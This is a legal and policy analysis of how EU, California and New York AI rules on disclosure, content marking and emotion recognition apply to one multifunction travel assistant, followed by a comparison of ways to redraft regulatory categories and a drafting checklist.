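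It is unclear whether the ban covers a system that infers emotions only as a secondary function. The Future of Privacy Forum gives the example of software that mainly transcribes meetings, and a travel assistant that adapts to its user's mood raises the same question. If the ban applies, the function is illegal and the high-risk requirements no longer matter. Fewer rules would then apply to the employee's conversation than to the private traveller's, but the consequences for the companies involved would be much worse.

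The agency could also breach the GDPR. In 2022, before the AI Act existed, Hungary's data protection authority ordered Budapest Bank to stop analysing emotions in its voice recordings. The authority treated the recordings as ordinary personal data, so its reasoning did not depend on whether they count as biometric data.

If the private traveller types the whole request, the emotion recognition and high-risk duties no longer apply, because the assistant infers any distress from words and not from a voice. The written reply needs a mark, whereas a live spoken one might have been exempt. The conversation still triggers two rules, but without the heaviest duties.

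The risk differs much less between voice and text than the law does, because a typed message can reveal as much distress as a voice. The travel agency could benefit from the same distinction. According to the law firm CMS's *EU Commission issues guidelines on prohibited AI practices*, the Commission considers inferences from written text to be outside the workplace ban, though a court could disagree.

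In the last variation, the assistant drafts the email, and the traveller checks the dates and sends it. The clerk is now dealing with the traveller, so Article 50(1) no longer requires disclosure, even if the wording is identical to an email the assistant would have sent itself. The marking duty still applies, but the Code of Practice does not call for a watermark on short texts, so if the email is short, the clerk may have no way to know that AI wrote it.

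A careful review reduces some risk, because the traveller can correct a wrong date and is clearly responsible for the message. But the provider owes the clerk a disclosure unless the traveller properly reviewed the email, and it can usually see only that the traveller pressed "send". A cautious provider could therefore include the disclosure in every message its system sends, and omit it only from drafts that users copy into their own email.

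### Duplication, gaps and uncertainty

The problems in this example are of four kinds: duplication, gaps, uncertainty and conflict.

The travel agency's post involves duplicate disclosures to people or software that the picture is AI-made. The provider marks the picture, the agency labels it, and a very large social network may add its own label to reduce the risk of deception.

This duplication adds little burden and may be useful. The network can use the provider's mark to find pictures that the agency forgot to label. If someone removes either the mark or the label, the other can still remain.

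When the private traveller posts the same picture, nobody has a firm duty to label it. This gap is deliberate, because the AI Act expressly excludes personal use. Authorities could hardly check everyone's posts, and few people would want to regulate a joke that someone sends to their family. But the exclusion also covers a private person's public posts, which can mislead as many people as a travel agency's.

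The application of the rules is least certain for the mood function, because its notice and its high-risk duties both depend on treating the traveller's voice as biometric data. The Commission relies on the AI Act's own definition, which is broader than the GDPR's because the data does not have to identify anyone. The Future of Privacy Forum objects that the Commission seems to have disregarded recital 14, under which the term should be interpreted in the light of the GDPR.

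If a court preferred the narrower definition, an assistant that cannot identify people by voice might need neither the notice nor the high-risk checks. That would remove two of the table's eight definite results. The Commission's reading seems more persuasive, because lawmakers left the wording about identification out of the AI Act's definition, and reading someone's mood can be intrusive even if the system does not know who they are.

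A court could settle what "biometric data" means, but the provider would still not know who will read the hotel's booking form. Some hotels process these forms automatically and others have a clerk read them, so the provider will remain uncertain about disclosure even if the law is clear.

### Whether helping suicidal users conflicts with EU law

If a company could obey one law only by breaking another, that would be more serious than any of these problems. The most plausible conflict involves the US laws that require companion chatbots to respond to suicidal users. California's law probably covers a general assistant with a memory and a warm voice. It is unclear whether a company can meet such a duty in a voice product without doing what the EU treats as emotion recognition.

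New York requires a protocol for suicidal statements, which a voice assistant can probably follow by turning speech into text, checking the words, and giving the user the number of a crisis line. This is unlikely to count as emotion recognition in the EU as long as the assistant relies on the words alone.

Suicidal people do not always say that they are suicidal, and some may insist in a slow, flat voice that they are fine. A company that fears a lawsuit like Megan Garcia's therefore has a reason to design its assistant to detect distress in users' voices as well as particular words.

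In the EU, inferring a suicidal intention from someone's voice would probably count as emotion recognition, because the definition includes intentions as well as emotions. Users would have to be notified, and the provider would have to meet the high-risk requirements from December 2027. These duties would make the function more expensive but not prohibit it.

The legal position is worse at work and in education, where the Future of Privacy Forum says the ban could cover suicidal intentions. The Forum also points out that the ban refers only to emotions, so it may not cover intentions. If the ban does cover them, a company could try to rely on the exception for medical or safety reasons, which includes protecting life and health.

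The Commission interprets the safety exception narrowly, even though preventing a suicide would seem to be exactly what it is for. The need must be explicit, and any use must be limited in time and scale. Therapeutic uses qualify only if the product is a certified medical device, and general monitoring for stress or burnout is excluded. A university could perhaps justify a tool for a student in immediate danger, but it would have much more trouble justifying an assistant that listened for distress in every student's voice all year.

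A company could avoid the problem by analysing voices only in the United States. This is fairly easy if a separate program detects distress, but harder with a fused model, which takes in tone and words together.

The company's own documents could also be used against it. California requires operators to publish their suicide protocol. If the protocol describes how the assistant checks users' voices for distress, an EU authority could cite it as evidence that emotion recognition is one of the system's intended purposes, since the European Commission considers a provider's public statements. A protocol that clearly limited voice analysis to US users would reduce this risk.

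There is therefore no direct conflict, but US law gives companies a reason to build a function that EU law discourages. Whether people die as a result depends on how well software can recognise suicidal people by their voices. The Commission doubts that AI can read emotions reliably, and a false alarm could distress someone. If the technology proves accurate, the case for a clearer safety exception will be much stronger.

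### Where California differs

Suppose the same private traveller is in California and the assistant has more than a million monthly users, so the state's AI Transparency Act applies to its provider. The results differ for at least six of the ten acts.

| Act | Result in the EU | Result in California |
|---|---|---|
| Responds to the user's mood | A notice that the assistant is AI, another about emotion recognition, and high-risk duties | Probably a suicide protocol; a notice that it is AI if people could otherwise be misled, or if the user is a known minor |
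| Summarises articles | The provider marks the text | No mark, because the duties exclude text |
| Removes dust from a photo | No mark | The provider may have to offer a visible notice |
| Generates the picture of the mayor | A hidden mark | A hidden mark and the option of a visible notice |
| Emails the hotel clerk | Disclosure and a hidden mark | Neither, unless the traveller uses the assistant to deceive the clerk |
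| Posts the picture | The network must let people report it as illegal | Federal law generally protects the network from liability for the post; large platforms have new state duties from January 2027 |

California's laws on chatbots and AI transparency contain no equivalent of the EU's emotion recognition rules, so an assistant can adapt to a user's voice without a special notice.

California's rule on visible notices covers altered content and, on its face, includes minor edits like the one to the dusty photo, which the EU exempts. This is unexpected because the EU generally has the broader marking duty.

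California law guarantees the traveller the option of putting a visible notice on the picture of the mayor, but does not require them to use it. EU law does not guarantee that option. A private person who wants people to believe the picture can therefore post it without a visible label in California or the EU.

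## Ways to redraft the categories

Some of the gaps in the trip example are deliberate, such as a private person's freedom to post an unlabelled picture. Others arise because the rules sort products by function, but this product performs almost every function. A lawmaker or standards body that wants to fix the unintended gaps has six main options, and existing laws use some form of each.

| Option | What makes a duty apply | Existing example |
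|---|---|---|
| Keep the functions | Something the system does, such as conversing | Article 50 of the AI Act |
| Assess each function separately | One risky function within a product | US policy on medical devices with several functions |
| Regulate the model | The model's general abilities, or the computing power used to train it | The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models |
| Regulate the developer | The company's size or spending | California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act |
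| Regulate the harm | An effect on people, whatever tool caused it | Maine's chatbot law |
| Create a category for agents | Software that acts for someone without a person checking each step | US state laws on electronic contracts |

All six have to deal with the number of things a general model can do. *Regulating Multifunctionality* (Coglianese and Crum, 2025) explains why this makes it hard for any single rule to work. A regulator can prescribe a precaution, such as a guard on a saw, but only if the products are much alike. It can require a result, but it needs a way to measure that result for every use. It can also make companies pay for harm afterwards, but someone has to notice the harm and trace it to its cause.

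Coglianese and Crum prefer management-based regulation, in which each company must look for the risks of its own product, plan how to control them and keep records that an inspector can check. Food safety law has long worked this way. Lawmakers who use this method still have to decide which companies and products it applies to.

### Keeping the functions

The first option is to keep the categories, let the duties accumulate and rely on guidance to keep them up to date. In *Polyphonic AI Regulation*, Lim (2026) defends a similar arrangement for four other bodies of law that apply to generative AI: antitrust, copyright, privacy and the right to control one's likeness. Lim wants regulators to coordinate these laws without merging them, so that each keeps its principles. The same reasoning supports Article 50, because its duties help different people, such as the hotel clerk and a journalist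 checking the mayor's picture.

Guidance can also change faster than legislation. The AI Act left the details of model suppliers' duties to a code of practice, which nearly a thousand stakeholders helped to draft. Uuk accepts that critics can reasonably ask whether the Act can rely so heavily on a voluntary code, but values the code as a way to update what regulators expect without amending the law.

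The main drawback is that guidance cannot repair a badly drawn category. *The AI Act and Technological Neutrality* (Meyers, Schnurr and Larouche, 2025), a paper for the think tank CERRE, gives an example from telecoms. (CERRE's members include regulators and technology companies, and Amazon and Microsoft supported the project.) In 2002 the EU defined an electronic communications service as one that mainly carries signals. This definition fit telephone companies well but excluded internet calling services, which people used for the same purpose. Telephone companies complained about the unequal treatment until the EU changed the definition.

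A category can also be too wide. HB 1709, a bill Texas legislators considered in early 2025, would have required impact assessments for AI that made decisions with a material effect on people's access to jobs, loans and other services. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, point out that a social network's algorithm decides who sees a job advertisement, so an employer that posted one might have had to write an impact assessment for using the network. They concede that a court might reject this reading as absurd, but an employer that skipped the assessment would have to rely on the court doing so.

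### Assessing one function at a time

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) treats a product with several functions as several products. The FDA's *Multiple Function Device Products* (2020) defines a function as a distinct purpose of the product, so software that stores, transfers and analyses data has three functions. The FDA reviews only the functions that need review as medical devices, and considers the others only as far as they affect the functions under review.

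The manufacturer applies a two-step test. It first asks whether another function affects the safety or effectiveness of the one under review, for example by supplying data for a calculation or sharing code, memory or a screen. If so, it asks whether the effect could be harmful. In its application, it must describe possible harmful effects and any helpful ones it wants to mention on the label. It keeps its assessment of the rest on file for inspectors.

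Suppose the assistant from the trip example gains a function that checks photos of moles for signs of cancer. The FDA would review the mole check and ignore the holiday planning unless it interfered with the mole check. The EU's draft guidelines would normally treat the whole assistant as high-risk.

The best argument for FDA's approach is that a harmless function does not need official review just because it shares a product with a risky one. Congress took this approach in 2016 for products that combine device functions with other software. FDA thinks the same principle suits all multifunction devices, including hardware.

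The approach works best when the functions are separate. FDA advises manufacturers to keep them apart in code and data so that the risky one is easier to review alone. Manufacturers cannot do this with a fused model, because the mole check and the holiday planning use the same trained parameters. They would always have to answer yes to the question about shared code, and retraining the model to plan better holidays could make it worse at reading moles. FDA allows for functions that cannot be separated, provided that the manufacturer analyses the connections between them and controls the risks. For a fused model, that could mean examining almost everything the model does.

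Another difficulty is that FDA still starts from the product's intended use. RAPS reported that Aldo Badano, an FDA official, told the agency's advisers in November 2024 that open-ended inputs and outputs make intended use hard to define. A year later the advisers discussed generative AI for mental health. According to FDA (2025), the chair said the meeting would focus only on devices intended for medical purposes, not on broadly available tools. General chatbots were therefore outside the meeting's focus, however many people use them as therapists.

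In August 2026, FDA published a discussion paper on how to assess generative AI devices, which may accept open-ended inputs and perform several subtasks (Applied Clinical Trials, 2026). Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) describes a proposed risk framework with two scales. One rates how independently a function acts, from offering information to full autonomy. A single assistant could then rate low for explaining a prescription and high for changing the dose. The discussion paper does not change FDA's policy.

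### Putting duties on the model

A lawmaker can regulate the company that supplies a model instead of regulating every product that uses it. Uuk defends the AI Act's duties on model suppliers on the grounds that thousands of applications may depend on one model, and that no single application fully reveals the model's risks. The supplier can also correct a fault in the model for everyone who builds on it.

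The lawmaker then has to decide which models to cover. The AI Act relies partly on the number of calculations used in training. The Commission's guidelines treat 10²³ calculations as a sign that a model is general-purpose. Above 10²⁵, the Act presumes that the model is among the most capable, whose suppliers have extra duties. Supporters of these thresholds argue that companies can measure the number of calculations early and that outsiders can verify it.

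The amount of computing power used to train a model is becoming a worse guide to what the model can do. Ball and Ramakrishnan cite o1-mini, a small OpenAI model from September 2024 that outperformed many larger ones at mathematics and coding. It almost certainly fell below the threshold of 10²⁶ operations in SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed that month. How to count computing power is also open to dispute. A regulator has to decide, for example, whether to include failed training runs or the computing power that another model used to produce training data.

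Meyers and colleagues describe a further problem with distillation, in which a large model is used to train a smaller one to produce similar results. Under the Commission's guidelines, the small model counts as part of the original if the original supplier distils it, but not if another company does. The suppliers of two small models with the same abilities and risks could therefore have different legal duties. Meyers and colleagues suggest the number of users as a better threshold, since it is easier to measure and harder to manipulate. It is better for harms that grow with a product's audience, but it would miss a dangerous model that had not yet been released.

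A model supplier also learns little about how people use the finished products, and the AI Act does little to change this. Companies that build on a model do not have to tell its supplier about a serious incident. Suppliers of the most capable models must report serious incidents to the authorities, but not to the other companies that use the same model. Suppliers of less capable models have no specific duty to report incidents, including deaths.

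Splitting duties between models and systems can also favour one way of building a product. The provider of a high-risk system needs written agreements with its outside suppliers, except for some open-source components. A company that joins three suppliers' models may need three agreements, while a rival that builds one combined model itself needs none for the model, even if customers could not tell the two products apart. Meyers and colleagues argue for "value-chain neutrality", the principle that the law should not prefer one arrangement of suppliers without a good reason. They accept that naming one responsible company before a product goes on sale avoids duplicated work, but they want every company in the chain to share what it knows once something has gone wrong.

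### Putting duties on the developer

Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate the companies that develop the most advanced AI, instead of particular models or uses. In their sample clause, a company is covered if it spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous year, or plans to in the current one. (Ball wrote the paper before joining the White House's science and technology office.)

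One proposal compares AI developers to banks. The law can approve drugs one at a time because a drug that has left the factory rarely becomes more dangerous through something the manufacturer does later. A bank's products can become risky overnight if its internal controls fail, so US law mostly regulates the bank itself. AI developers resemble banks because they also create risks that don't come from any one finished product. For example, a thief could steal a training method, or a faulty model could help to build its successor.

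Regulating the company also avoids having to define what counts as a new model. Suppose a law requires developers to publish a description of how their models should behave. If the law applies to individual models, it has to specify whether each small update needs a new description. Lawmakers can avoid this by requiring the company to keep an up-to-date description that covers every model it offers, however it distinguishes between them.

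California and New York combine the two approaches. Their heavier duties apply only to large companies that train at least one very large model.

| | Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample clause | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the company | More than $1 billion a year spent on advanced AI research and development | More than $500 million in annual revenue | More than $500 million in annual revenue |
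| Size of the model | No threshold | More than 10²⁶ training operations | More than 10²⁶ training operations |
| Deadline for reporting a serious safety incident | None proposed | Usually 15 days | 72 hours |
| Start date | None; a proposal | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |

New York's legislature originally set a threshold of $100 million in spending on computing power, but later amendments replaced it with California's revenue test. Ball and Ramakrishnan's clause and New York's original test would both cover a new company that raises $2 billion from investors, spends it on training and has nothing to sell yet. Under the revenue tests, the same company would escape the heavier duties. Revenue is easier to verify, but spending is a better sign of who is building the most powerful systems.

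Ball and Ramakrishnan consider two objections. The first is that a developer might divide its spending among subsidiaries to stay below the threshold. They reply that banking and labour law already have tests for companies under common control, and that so few companies develop frontier AI that such a scheme would be obvious. The second, which they find harder, is that a rule for the largest developers will miss many of the risks if dangerous abilities spread to cheap models. They admit they have no very good answer for the risks it misses.

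ARI (2026), a US advocacy group, sees another weakness in the state laws. By its count, three states require large developers to have safety frameworks. But in *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, it objects that no existing law requires those frameworks to be adequate for the risks, and that the three leading developers have each weakened or worked around their own commitments. Management-based regulation often has this problem, because a company that writes its own plan can write an easy one. One proposed remedy is an industry body whose rules would legally bind every frontier developer. Lawfare reports that the US executive branch is considering one, though critics fear that the industry would capture it or that its rules would stifle development.

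A company's size is usually the wrong test for function-based rules, because the hotel clerk needs the same notice from a small firm's agent as from a large firm's. Ball and Ramakrishnan's proposal addresses a different problem, the risks of the most advanced AI, so it is an alternative to regulating the model and could operate alongside rules on disclosure and marking.

### Writing the rule around the harm

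A lawmaker can also prohibit or control an effect without mentioning how it is produced. Meyers and colleagues make the general argument that a law which specifies the result and leaves companies to choose the method treats similar products alike and does not need rewriting whenever the technology changes. Maine's chatbot law works this way, as do several deepfake laws that apply whether or not someone used AI.

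Coglianese and Crum doubt that liability after the event can control general-purpose AI, because so many uses are hard to monitor. Under the disclosure rules, for example, someone who never learns that a salesperson was a machine will not complain, and a regulator that receives no complaints may conclude that the law is working.

Some function-based rules also have benefits that depend on wide compliance, even though a single violation may harm nobody. For example, a detector becomes useful only when most providers mark most of their pictures, including harmless ones. A law that applied only to misleading pictures would give providers little reason to build a marking system, because they cannot know in advance which pictures someone will use to mislead people.

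Rules about harm can also be hard to apply before launch. A provider can check whether its product generates video, but whether a video will mislead people depends on who sees it and where. Meyers and colleagues acknowledge that general wording can burden small companies more, because they have fewer resources to work out what it requires.

### Creating a category for agents

A law for agents could require them to identify themselves, keep a log of their actions or ask for approval before taking irreversible steps. Meyers and colleagues make much of the case for a separate category for agents but do not recommend one. They describe how an agent might converse with someone, generate content and then perform a high-risk task, so the rules that apply to it keep changing. A cautious provider might respond by applying the strictest rules to everything, including harmless tasks.

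They also argue that the AI Act places most duties on the provider, although the deployer sets an agent's goals and limits and is often better placed to control it. Gardhouse and colleagues' doubts about regulating agents through the categories of models and systems support this view. A category for agents could divide the duties between provider and deployer differently from the start.

US contract law already has a category for automated agents. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model law that nearly every state has adopted, defines an "electronic agent" as an automated means of starting an action or responding without review by an individual. Two such agents can form a contract even if no person knew about it. The category has lasted partly because it has a narrow purpose, to prevent automation from making a contract invalid.

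A broader category would be hard to define. Most general assistants can now use tools, so a definition based on tool use would cover nearly all of them and add little to the existing term "AI system". Under a definition based on independence, whether an assistant counted as an agent would depend on settings that users can change. In the trip example, the assistant acts as an agent when it emails the hotel clerk, but not when it drafts the same email for the traveller to send. The best argument for the category concerns particular duties, such as identification and approval, but a lawmaker can attach those to the act of contacting someone or making a payment without defining an agent.

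### One disclosure clause, redrafted twice

The wording of a chatbot clause shows how much the choice matters. The EU's present rule and two alternatives could read as follows:

- Present rule: a provider must design an AI system intended to interact directly with people so that they learn it is AI, unless this is obvious.
- Harm version: a company must not supply or use an automated system that is likely to mislead a reasonable person into believing they are dealing with a human, unless that person receives clear notice.
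- Agent version: the provider of an AI agent must ensure that it identifies itself as AI to every person, website and service it deals with on someone's behalf.

| System | Present rule | Harm version | Agent version |
|---|---|---|---|
| An assistant that only chats with the person who opened it | Covered | Mostly released | Released |
| A helpdesk bot with a robotic name that only answers questions | Covered | Probably released | Released |
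| Emma, the sales agent with a human name, if it also takes orders | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| A scripted sales program with a human name and photo | Not covered | Newly covered | Not covered |
| An agent that emails a hotel clerk in the style of a person | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| An agent that fills in a form that only software reads | Not covered | Not covered | Newly covered |

The harm version fits the experiments on disclosure fairly well. It drops many notices from chat windows, where people usually know they are talking to AI, and keeps them for phone calls, where people may not. It also covers scripted programs, which can deceive a customer just as well as Emma can.

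The harm version's weakness is that it relies on a "reasonable person". The Commission's test takes account of children and others who may not recognise a chatbot, but a court applying the harm version might consider only an average adult. The lawmaker could fix this by making the rule refer to the audience that the company should expect. Even then, a company would find it harder to check whether a product's name and tone of voice are misleading than whether the product converses.

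The agent version would help website operators, who get nothing from the present rule when an agent visits their site. But companies could easily avoid it. If the retailer removed Emma's ability to take orders and left the sales talk unchanged, Emma might no longer count as an agent, even though customers would be just as likely to take it for a person. This version would work better as an addition to the present rule than as a replacement.

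All three clauses require only what Coglianese and Crum call "existence disclosure", which tells people that AI is present. A customer could learn that Emma is a machine without learning that the retailer has instructed it to recommend the most expensive model. A lawmaker mainly worried about persuasion would need a clause that required companies to disclose the system's purpose.

### A drafting checklist

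Before adopting a clause, a drafter can test it on one request that involves many functions, such as the trip. The answers to the following questions should be clear from the text, without help from guidance.

| Point | What the drafter should settle | Mistake to avoid |
|---|---|---|
| Unit | Whether the duty applies to a model, a system, a service, an output or a company, and whether one function brings in the whole product | Naming a whole product when the evidence concerns one feature, as when the Commission designated "ChatGPT" on figures for its search function |
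| Trigger | Whether the duty depends on ability, presentation, actual use or effect, and how a company can check this before it has to act | Rewarding ignorance, as California does by requiring reminders only for users whom the operator knows to be minors |
| Duty-holder | Who is able to do what the clause requires, who must give them the necessary information, and what happens if one company has two roles or nobody has any | Assuming a fixed chain of suppliers |
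| Mixed outputs | What to do when one answer contains both covered and exempt material, or one edit makes both minor and major changes | Relying on a separation between functions that a fused model cannot provide |
| Review | Which changes to a product require a new classification, such as a new tool, purpose or audience, and what evidence should lead to a change in the law | Fixing a technical threshold that nobody can update; the AI Act lets the Commission adjust its figure of 10²⁵ |
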